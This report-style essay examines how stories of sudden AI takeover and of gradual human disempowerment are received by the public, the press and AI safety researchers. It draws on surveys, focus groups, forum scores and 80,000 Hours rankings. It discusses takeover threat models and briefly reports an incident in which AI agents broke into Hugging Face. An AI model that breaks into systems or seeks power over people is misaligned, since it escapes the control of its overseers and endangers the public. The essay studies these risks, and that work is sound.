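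Personal relevance seems to help. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The other themes were inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. None of the messages was about people gradually losing influence. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and Battiston and colleagues found such predictions to be a poor guide to what people do.

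This result looks encouraging for slow-erosion stories, since jobs are the most familiar part of many of them. But in focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who retrains in response to automation believes the story and acts on it, but does nothing to slow the erosion of human influence.

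### An incident makes a threat believable

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the polling firm Engagious ran with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. In July the script cited warnings by the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Many participants dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering. In August the script described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them. They brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

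The comparison is not controlled, because the firm also changed other parts of the script. In August, for example, it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Still, the result counts against the idea that takeover stories are always harder to believe than stories of slow erosion. One real break-in can make a takeover story plausible, and slow erosion rarely produces an incident like that. The nearest equivalent might be a city that switches off a faulty AI system and finds that its staff can no longer do the work.

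The claim that AI makes people "dumber", a common theme of slow-erosion stories, had little effect in July because people who used AI did not think it was happening to them, though they worried about children. A message that AI is "dehumanizing" did much better.

The participants supported six specific policies, including incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. People may not need to believe in a catastrophe to support policies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. This fits the research on remedies, in which people respond better when they think an action will work.

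### The closest comparisons

No published experiment appears to have directly compared how people respond to a sudden takeover and to a gradual loss of control. The nearest evidence on concern is *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

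The survey results weakly favour slow erosion. The ratings in the middle of the list were close together, so a repeat of the survey could easily produce a different order. The descriptions also differed in more than speed. The short definition of superintelligence called it a "hypothetical scenario", while the one about ceding control described AI as already taking on more and more functions. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher among the half of participants who also read longer descriptions with examples, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

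AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal set of polls from 2024, tested whether arguments change people's beliefs. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument and estimated it again. One of the arguments, which *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls "loss of control via inferiority", resembles a slow-erosion story. In this argument, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to it.

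That argument did about as well as two others in which AI is a rival species or a capable agent with bad goals. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did better than all three. But the differences mean little, because the arguments in the main poll raised estimates by an average of only about 1.3 percentage points, and 15 per cent of people lowered theirs. People found a control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, more compelling than most of the real ones. In the first poll, which also listed counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

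A direct test would need stories that differ in as little as possible. Researchers could write four versions with the same characters, length and ending, in which people permanently lose control of their society:

| | Control lost by 2032 | Control lost by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Version A | Version B |
| Many small steps | Version C | Version D |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of a decisive event, and comparing the columns the effect of time. A fifth group would read an unrelated story. The researchers would need several writers for each version, since one lively text could otherwise decide the result. They could also add a specific remedy to half the copies.

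Afterwards, participants would estimate how likely the ending was, rank AI against other political issues, and choose whether to sign a real petition or donate part of their payment. A follow-up a month later would show whether any effects lasted. The experiment would have to be large, because few people act. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 5 per cent in the share who sign. About 400 per group would be enough to detect a small change in belief (a fifth of a standard deviation), so a study sized to measure belief could easily miss a real effect on action.

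### Whether wider belief brings political support

Some advocates want to use slow-erosion stories to reach people who reject takeover stories. One online forum commenter argued that they are "easier for many people to swallow" and so could create more public awareness and political will. A voter who finds scheming machines absurd may still worry about companies that no longer need workers. The Clearer Thinking survey gives this idea some support, since overall concern about AI did not depend on whether people were conservative or progressive.

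People usually reply that belief without urgency changes little. The same commenter partly agreed, noting that people can see a decline coming and still fail to stop it because each of them gains from carrying on. Another forum reader admitted strongly supporting many ideas "only to never talk about them again", mostly for lack of time. The gap between 43 and 3 per cent in the petition experiment suggests that this reader is typical.

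A political movement does not need everyone to act. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3 per cent would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, assuming the whole population responded as their participants did. A small group that felt the issue was urgent could campaign for a law that a much larger group merely approved of. Many of the campaigners might be people who fear a takeover, while people who fear slow erosion might make up much of the larger group.

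The two groups would also have to want the same law. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about immediate harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that campaigns might win only superficial measures such as age limits. Even the stronger rules would mainly address whether an AI system is safe to use, so a ministry could still hand its officials' last remaining decisions to a system that had passed every audit.

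## How widely the two kinds of story have travelled

CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* on 19 October 2026, nearly 21 months after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. The headline implies that slow-erosion stories have reached few people. The available figures mostly support this for the general public. Among AI safety researchers, the gap in reach between the two kinds of story is much smaller and may not exist.

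### Readers, viewers and buyers

*AI 2027* quickly found an audience. Its team counted visitors to the website for the first few weeks, and the non-profit that designed the site later gave a total for the year. 80,000 Hours turned the scenario into a YouTube video. The other well-known takeover story of 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), came out on 16 September and soon entered the *New York Times* bestseller lists. The online post *iabied is on the nyt bestseller list* lists its positions.

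| Work | What the figure measures | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Visitors to the website | Almost 1 million | Spring 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | Visitors to the website | About 5 million | All of 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | Viewers of one podcast interview | 166,000 | Spring 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | Views of the 80,000 Hours video | 8.9 million | December 2025 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Place among nonfiction books, print and e-book combined | 7th | Autumn 2025 |
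| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Place among hardcover nonfiction books | 8th | Autumn 2025 |

Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have published a count of their readers, so nobody can say how many times larger the audience for *AI 2027* was. Citations would be a poor substitute, because academics cite papers much more readily than websites or popular books. Press coverage gives a rough idea of the difference. By the end of 2025, journalists had written many hundreds of stories about *AI 2027*, in more than a dozen languages, and the American vice president had read it. *Gradual Disempowerment* got some attention from the trade press, including an article in The Decoder, *Study warns*, which summarised the argument accurately and called the danger a "lesser-known existential risk".

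The large figures are weaker evidence of reach than they look. Viewers of the 80,000 Hours video watched it for 1.4 million hours in total, an average of just over nine minutes per view, or 29 per cent of the video. A bestseller list gives a book's rank but not the number of copies sold, and one reader of the post about the lists wondered what the rank meant when the book had so few reviews on Amazon. The website's designers guessed that about 100 million people had read or watched something about *AI 2027*, but they made that guess in an appeal for donations, which gave them a reason to estimate high.

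Some of the gap probably comes from design, the writers' reputations and publicity rather than the plot. A research paper gets none of this help. *AI 2027*'s designers credited themselves with about 30 per cent of its impact. Kokotajlo had already written a popular forecast in 2021, and Alexander had a large following as a blogger. 80,000 Hours spent about $160,000 on its video, including staff time, and announced it in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people.

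The same team's next video, with the same presenter and a similar budget, was about the episode in 2025 when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". By December 2025 it had 2.7 million views, less than a third as many as the *AI 2027* video, though it had also been out for three months less. Neither video tells a slow-erosion story, so a threefold difference in views can easily arise for reasons other than the kind of story, such as the novelty of a new channel.

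But videos about *AI 2027* also did well for people unconnected to that team. A BBC World Service video was an unusual success for the BBC, and a YouTuber called Mithuna got about eight times her normal audience with hers. 80,000 Hours thinks the topic was probably a major factor, and that people kept watching because it was a story. One test would be for the same team to film a slow-erosion story on the same budget. That would measure only attention, since 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change what anyone does.

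### The press discovers "gradual disempowerment"

The CBS News article opens with the new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and its summary quotes a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". The subject reached a national news organisation partly because the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that supports news coverage of AI, pays for the fellowship held by the reporter, Shaun Raviv.

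The headline is only weak evidence that the scenario was unknown. Telling people they have never heard of something can attract clicks, and CBS News did not report a survey of whether its readers knew of the scenario.

A day later, the technology site Futurism repeated parts of the CBS interviews in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026). One was with Jay Chooi, who heads a company that evaluates robots in the workplace. Chooi put gradual disempowerment at "the very top" of a list of worries and said many people feel powerless because solving it would take the whole of society.

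Eisenpress (2024) used almost the same phrase as a title, *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, a year before the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, whom Landymore credited with coining the term. The Eisenpress piece appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The phrase had therefore been in public use for more than two and a half years when CBS News presented the idea as new. Eisenpress introduced it by asking whether an AI takeover could happen gradually, so even the people promoting the idea then explained it as a kind of takeover.

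Journalists still put quick disasters first when they list the dangers of AI. In September 2026, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* introduced its subject with an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and a planet turned into paper clip factories. All three are easy to picture, and the first two could unfold fast enough to suit daily news coverage.

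### Scores on a researchers' forum

Many AI safety researchers publish on an online forum where readers vote posts up or down. As of June 2026, the scores showed no consistent preference for takeover stories.

In June 2022, "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", which argues that AI systems could win a conflict with humanity, scored 170. A year later, "A Disneyland Without Children", a short story about an automated economy with no people left, scored 137. In March 2026, the slow-erosion piece scored higher. "Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy", whose title could summarize the slow-erosion argument, scored 161. Nine days later, "The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios", about disasters involving artificial superintelligence, scored 144.

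Scores for posts about the 2025 paper varied just as much. Kulveit's follow-up essay, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches", scored 151 in February 2025, while Davidson's sceptical notes scored 64 that August. "Catastrophe through Chaos", posted two days before Kulveit's essay, scored 206, but it doesn't fit neatly into either kind of story.

Differences of 20 or 30 points probably mean very little. "A Disneyland Without Children" appeared on a second forum with an overlapping readership on the same day and scored 14 there, about a tenth of its score on the first. All these posts link to Christiano's essay, so they are not a fair sample of what researchers write, and they leave out most posts about takeover. A count of all posts on each subject would be more informative, but it would need a rule for classifying essays like Christiano's that contain both kinds of story.

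*What failure looks like* is the best evidence that researchers have not ignored slow erosion. By June 2026, more than 200 forum posts and comments linked to the essay, including reading lists for introductory courses, annual reviews of the field and a funder's list of research it wanted to support. However, people who cite it may have in mind either Part I, which describes slow erosion, or Part II, which describes a sudden breakdown. One later reviewer praised Part II "in particular" as a description of the kind of scenario they were trying to prevent.

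Academic reviewers have taken the idea seriously too. ICML accepted *Position*, the conference version of the 2025 paper, as a position paper, which is a category for arguments that deserve discussion. Few forum posts pass academic review, though acceptance does not mean that the reviewers agreed with the paper's conclusion.

### What researchers thought likely in 2020

Takeover stories might deserve more attention if they were much more likely to come true. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett put the question to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance. They received 75 replies and published a summary in June 2021. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

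- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking systems fail catastrophically, as in Part II of Christiano's essay.
- AI systems pursue measurable targets instead of what people care about, as in Part I.
- A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

No named scenario was rated clearly more likely than the others. The median estimate for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the average was between 15 and 18 per cent. "Other scenarios" had a higher median of 20 per cent and a higher average of 25 per cent. The measurable-targets story therefore seemed about as likely as the sudden rise of a superintelligence.

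Respondents gave these percentages after being told to assume that an AI catastrophe would occur. A researcher who saw a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and gave the story about measurable targets 15 per cent, would put the overall chance of that story coming true at 1.5 per cent.

Respondents also disagreed more than the similar averages suggest. Every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, and nearly all respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. Their confidence in their own figures was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

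The wording of the measurable-targets scenario affected its score in two ways. It required only that people permanently lose "some influence over the future", a milder and so more believable outcome than most slow-erosion stories describe. But it also excluded any case in which one of the first two scenarios occurred as well. Someone who agreed with Christiano that a robot takeover would soon follow the slow decline would have had to count that future under another heading. The survey is therefore little guide to how many researchers expected erosion followed by a takeover.

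Two of the five scenarios, the hostile superintelligence and the influence-seeking systems, resemble takeover stories. Their averages add up to between 30 and 36 per cent, about twice the figure for measurable targets. If researchers had divided their attention in proportion to these estimates, they would have spent about twice as much time on takeover as on slow erosion of this kind. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett thought the actual division was much less even, noting that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others despite its similar score. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents considered the superintelligence scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field.

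The survey is now dated, as researchers answered it more than two years before ChatGPT appeared and more than four before *Gradual Disempowerment*. Nobody seems to have repeated the question since. 80,000 Hours, which now has a page on gradual disempowerment, says it is "very uncertain" how likely the various versions are.

### How the stories change in the retelling

A story can also change as it reaches a large audience. In 2019 the news site Vox published an article about *What failure looks like*, and Carl Shulman complained about it in the comments on the essay. The article said that Christiano's first scenario "envisions human irrelevance" and did not exactly involve extinction. Shulman thought people would conclude that no robot army ever seizes control, although in his view the scenario does lead to such a takeover.

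Christiano accepted part of the blame for what he agreed was "a miscommunication about the end state", and said the last sentence of Part I had contributed most to it. That sentence refers to the time when humanity spreads through the stars, which suggests a very long decline, but he thought the whole period might look brief to an onlooker.

Vox also misunderstood the word "influence". It said that start-up founders need to influence investors and campaigners need to influence members of Congress, so machine learning would probably produce programs that are very good at influencing people. Christiano meant something much broader, with control of the military as a central example, and his argument did not require the systems to be persuasive. He told Shulman that he should probably change the word, but the essay still uses it. He preferred it to "power", which he expected to start arguments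 about what power is.

Christiano thought Vox had described Part I better than Part II. Part I suited an article that contrasted his views with *The Terminator*, and he admitted that Part II was more like the film. He could not tell whether Vox drew the contrast because it had misread Part II, or the other way round. People were still arguing about the film in 2022, when a forum post called "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not" scored 191, more than any of the slow-erosion posts mentioned above.

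Vox made Christiano's story gentler, but other writers have made slow erosion sound worse. Scott Alexander reported the 2020 survey in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and renamed the measurable-targets scenario "Goodharting ourselves to death", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. He added a robot policeman who cuts the crime rate by making crimes hard to report, and a king whose courtiers flatter him while his kingdom falls apart. Both are easier to remember than Christiano's sentences about law enforcement and legislation. But the new name mentions death, while respondents had estimated the chance that people would lose some of their influence, which could happen without anyone dying.

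Landymore changed the subject as well as the tone. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with companies and governments that no longer need people. Landymore quotes Kulveit's point that no AI has to plan a power grab, but most of the examples are about individuals who let AI think for them, such as students who hand over their homework and hikers stranded on a mountain after following a chatbot's directions. Using chatbots less can protect readers who are afraid of becoming "empty vessels", but it would do nothing about a government that no longer depends on its citizens.

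## Why AI safety researchers have given slow erosion less attention

Many AI safety researchers have read about slow erosion, but few have made it their main work. In August 2025 Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the subject was still "massively understudied". Some who study it suspect their colleagues of avoiding an uncomfortable argument. Others think those colleagues looked at it briefly and sensibly chose to work on something else.

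### Kulveit's four patterns

Jan Kulveit's February 2025 essay "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches" draws on about a year and a half of conversations. He was puzzled that thoughtful people who could discuss other existential risks kept avoiding this one, and did so in similar ways. He left out people who were simply misinformed about AI.

One of these ways is the shell game, named after the street trick in which the pea is never under the cup the player chooses. Someone hears that people could lose their economic power and answers that the state will redistribute income. When Kulveit points out that the state may need its citizens less, they appeal to democratic culture, and if AI could change culture too, they suggest there might be an economic remedy. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all come to need people less at the same time,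 so each would be under more strain just when the others relied on it. Kulveit met this pattern most often among specialists in a single field.

He uses the term "the flinch" for when researchers change the subject. For example, a researcher agrees that AI could make human workers less important, then wants to discuss whether machines will ever outcompete people at giving massages. Others say that he is only retelling Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems. This response is not always evasive, since the two accounts do overlap.

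Alignment researchers often leave the problem to future AI. Kulveit summarizes their view as "either future aligned AIs will solve it or we are doomed anyway". He concedes that better thinking might be enough to solve the problem. But he expects weaker AI systems to change companies and governments long before more capable ones arrive, and those companies and governments will decide whose wishes the later systems serve.

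The last pattern is that AI companies and researchers have incentives to focus on other risks. The leading companies grew out of worries about power and technical risks, and their plans for a good outcome rely on their influence over the technology. Kulveit doubts that they could do much about a slow decline in which the technology works as intended. He cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which he finds detailed about curing diseases but extremely vague about how the economy would work once AI had overtaken human labour. Outside the companies, researchers have built careers and networks around other risks. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously, and thought it spanned too many disciplines to make a good grant proposal.

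All this is Kulveit's own account of conversations he remembered. His co-authors had not endorsed it, though they had sometimes noticed similar patterns, and he ended by saying that he did not know what was going on. He is also not neutral, because people whose arguments fail to persuade have a reason to blame the audience.

### What readers replied

One reader told Kulveit that he was overcomplicating things: "Most people just think you're wrong upon hearing a short summary". This reader had stopped after the paper's executive summary because they expected AI to advance faster than the paper assumed, power to be more concentrated, and alignment to be hard whatever the goal. Kulveit answered that most people ignore most arguments, and that he was describing people who had engaged with this one. He added that the patterns he described seemed peculiar to AI safety circles and that other audiences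 reacted differently.

Another reader blamed the effort of evaluating such work. In this reader's view, plenty of people have a grand theory of what AI will do to civilisation, most of these theories are bad, and it takes time to find the good ones. The reader predicted that making the arguments 50 per cent better would persuade few people, while a strong recommendation from somebody prestigious would persuade many. Someone replied that the paper's introduction takes only ten minutes and little effort to read. The first reader had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper, knew its authors, and still hadn't found it easy.

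Both replies explain the low attention by the ordinary behaviour of busy people, without assuming any special reluctance to face the subject. They do not explain the shell game, in which people who have understood the argument expect a solution from the field they know least about. If everyone does this, nobody looks for a solution. As one commenter pointed out, this is a specific mistake in reasoning, whatever the motive.

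Researchers may also prefer problems with a clearer next step. Sam Marks, who works on technical alignment, gave himself as an example in a comment on Kulveit's essay, listed in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*. He had not read the paper, but he had heard similar arguments a few months earlier, thought them important and did not know how to refute them. He had many ideas about technical alignment but none about gradual disempowerment ("GD"). He wrote that this created "an impulse to dismiss away GD-type concerns" so that he could justify continuing the work he knew how to do.

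Marks still thought he was right to continue his technical work because it was going well, but he suggested that other people in alignment and governance consider switching. His comment therefore supports both explanations, since he noticed a bias in himself and also had a good reason for the decision it favoured.

A few months after the paper came out, Raymond Douglas, one of its authors, tried to supply the missing next steps by publishing a list of research projects. These included finding indicators of human influence, working out the best versions of the paper's counterarguments, and simulating how ideas spread among hundreds of AI agents. Douglas expected that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised feedback to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan. On one forum the list received only one comment, an automated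 summary, though he had asked people to write to him privately.

Duvenaud instead thinks people never needed to study the subject. In his view they have been living "in easy mode", hardly steering their civilisation, and this did little harm because civilisation depended on their work. He also complains that many economists assume AI will always complement human labour, and so never model the case that worries him.

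### The case for working on takeover first

The low attention could also be justified. A takeover would cut slow erosion short, so erosion matters most if no takeover happens first. Kulveit accepts this, but says erosion makes coups more likely. Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem, which people face only if they have solved alignment and avoided the other early disasters. If most of the danger lies in the first phase, most of the work should focus on that phase. Slow erosion might also leave more time to respond, although Mowshowitz warns that it could take only a few years.

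A member of a research group that had discussed the paper gave three further reasons for putting other work first. First, people would probably foresee the bad outcomes and prevent them, especially with help from AI. Second, the versions that seemed more likely also seemed less bad, more "alien" than terrible. Third, it was hard to see how anyone could avoid the outcomes that were bad. A critic replied that foreseeing a social dilemma does not solve it, and that a problem may need more early work because nobody knows how to solve it. The critic also considered it a fallacy to assume that other people will deal with a problem if it is real.

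None of this settles how many people should work on slow erosion. Davidson's guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that total disempowerment with aligned AI is a tenth as likely as the more familiar catastrophes, concerns the size of the danger, but the value of an extra researcher also depends on how many are already there. Suppose that an extra person's contribution is proportional to the danger and inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. With invented figures:

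| | Takeover | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 20% | 2% |
| People working on it | 1,000 | 20 |
| Percentage points per person | 0.02 | 0.1 |

An extra researcher would then do five times as much good working on slow erosion as on takeover, even though slow erosion is ten times less likely. But if the lack of clear next steps made that researcher only a tenth as effective, they would do twice as much good working on takeover. Someone could therefore believe, without contradiction, that slow erosion deserves far less attention than takeover but more than it now gets.

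### Bias or judgement

If researchers neglect slow erosion as a matter of judgement, they should be able to name the beliefs behind that judgement and should change their plans when those beliefs change. A researcher who neglects it because she expects a takeover by 2030 should become more interested in it if no takeover has happened by then. If she finds a new reason for neglecting it each time an old one fails, that looks more like the avoidance Kulveit describes.

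Several comparisons would help to explain why slow erosion gets less attention. If incentives matter, employees of AI companies should dismiss the slow-erosion thesis more often than outsiders who give the same odds of a takeover and the same dates. If the main obstacle is the effort of reading the paper, researchers who are paid to study all of it should take it more seriously than those who see only a summary. Each field may also assume that institutions outside its expertise will protect people. To test this, somebody could ask economists and political scientists how well the institutions they study would protect people if all the others failed. If the economists relied on the state and the political scientists relied on the economy, at least one group would be wrong.

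Nobody seems to have made these comparisons. The 2020 survey of researchers is slight evidence against the idea that researchers simply pay more attention to likelier scenarios, because respondents thought the measurable-targets story about as likely as a sudden superintelligence, which had received far more scrutiny. But people now mainly explain the difference in attention by which problem would come first and which would be easier to work on, and the survey covered neither question.

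Some researchers also avoid the term "gradual disempowerment". Richard Ngo predicted that people who dislike the idea of an AI takeover would use it to count themselves as part of AI safety without facing that danger. He therefore planned to describe related research as "understanding power" instead. Other people worried that campaigners against AI's present harms would adopt the phrase, and that the subject would then divide political parties.

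One of the paper's authors thought this risk was real but had seen little sign of it. The author described an odd coalition of people who would rather not think about the problem. Some believe everyone will die soon and nothing should distract from this, some want a responsible company to win the race, and some would prefer AI safety to be a neat technical puzzle.

### Where 80,000 Hours ranks the problem

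80,000 Hours advises people on which problems to work on, so its rankings both reflect and influence which problems get attention. According to its *Author archive*, it published profiles of gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled power grabs in April 2025. That June, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) placed power grabs near the top and gradual disempowerment among the "emerging priorities", a group it called "currently more speculative". It also suggested that power grabs might be more important to work on than AI takeover, because so few people were working on them. Few people were working on gradual disempowerment either, so neglect alone does not explain the difference in ranking.

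The ranking did not change much over the following year. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed AI takeover first and power concentration second. Slow erosion had one line in a group of five shorter entries: "Competition could force humanity to incrementally cede control to AI." That group still appeared above great power conflict, factory farming and climate change, so slow erosion ranked low only in comparison with other dangers from AI. In June 2026, the 80,000 Hours website still listed power-seeking AI under "core problems" and gradual disempowerment under "emerging priorities".

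The 80,000 Hours profile is labelled "exploratory". It suggests four places where people might be able to do relevant research: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the work on the 2025 paper; Forethought Research; Rethink Priorities; and Coefficient Giving, a large funder. These organisations may not all have a programme on the subject.

The list is not an independent check on the field's beliefs, because 80,000 Hours draws on advice from Forethought and Coefficient Giving, among others, and Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. Earlier rankings also influence later ones. In the forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent*, a staff member described treating the previous list as a starting point to update from. This is a reasonable way to keep the rankings from changing with fashion, but it puts new problems at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours says it is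 "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in at least some ways.

### Research since the paper

Attention to slow erosion has risen since January 2025, but from a low level. By August 2025 Duvenaud had organised a workshop, which Forethought's *Politics and power post automation* calls "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria". Such labels were chosen deliberately, although "gradual disempowerment" would have been an easier brand, so a search for that phrase will miss some of the work.

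Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the workshop produced no decisive results but felt like "the beginnings of a field". He was most pleased by a disagreement over a talk which argued that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens' welfare. This claim about the distant future was clear enough for another participant to rebut it, using a game-theory model in which two rival powers settle into a stable arrangement and still spend generously.

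The workshop also suggests that attention to a problem can lead to concrete next steps, as well as result from them. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the AI research organisation Transluce, had no proposal when he agreed to speak, but came up with one for his talk. He suggested filling the internet with high-quality examples of AI systems doing useful work in a morally good way, so that anyone who later trained a model on internet text would get a better-behaved one by default. Duvenaud did not think this would solve the problem, but he was encouraged that an invitation had been enough to produce a concrete idea.

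More work followed in 2026, including Sahoo's model of shrinking capacity and the study of Claude conversations that Douglas and Duvenaud co-wrote. *How can economists have an impact* (2026), a guide to research on AI risks, summarizes gradual disempowerment and lists open questions, which may help with the shortage of economists that Kulveit complained about. The thesis has also attracted newcomers. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* is by someone who describes themselves as relatively new to AI safety, and *Human empowerment in an AI society* calls the problem "one of the central failure modes of advanced AI".

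Papers and posts on slow erosion are easier to find than figures on its funding or staff. There seems to be no published total of funders' spending on it, so Kulveit's remark about grant proposals is hard to check, and no one has counted the researchers. Work on takeover may have grown just as fast over the same period, in which case slow erosion's share of attention has not risen.

There is no good evidence that the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 turned researchers back towards sudden failures, though it did make catastrophe more believable to people in the Engagious focus groups. The latest 80,000 Hours ranking described here dates from the month before the break-in, and CBS News published its article on gradual disempowerment three months after it.
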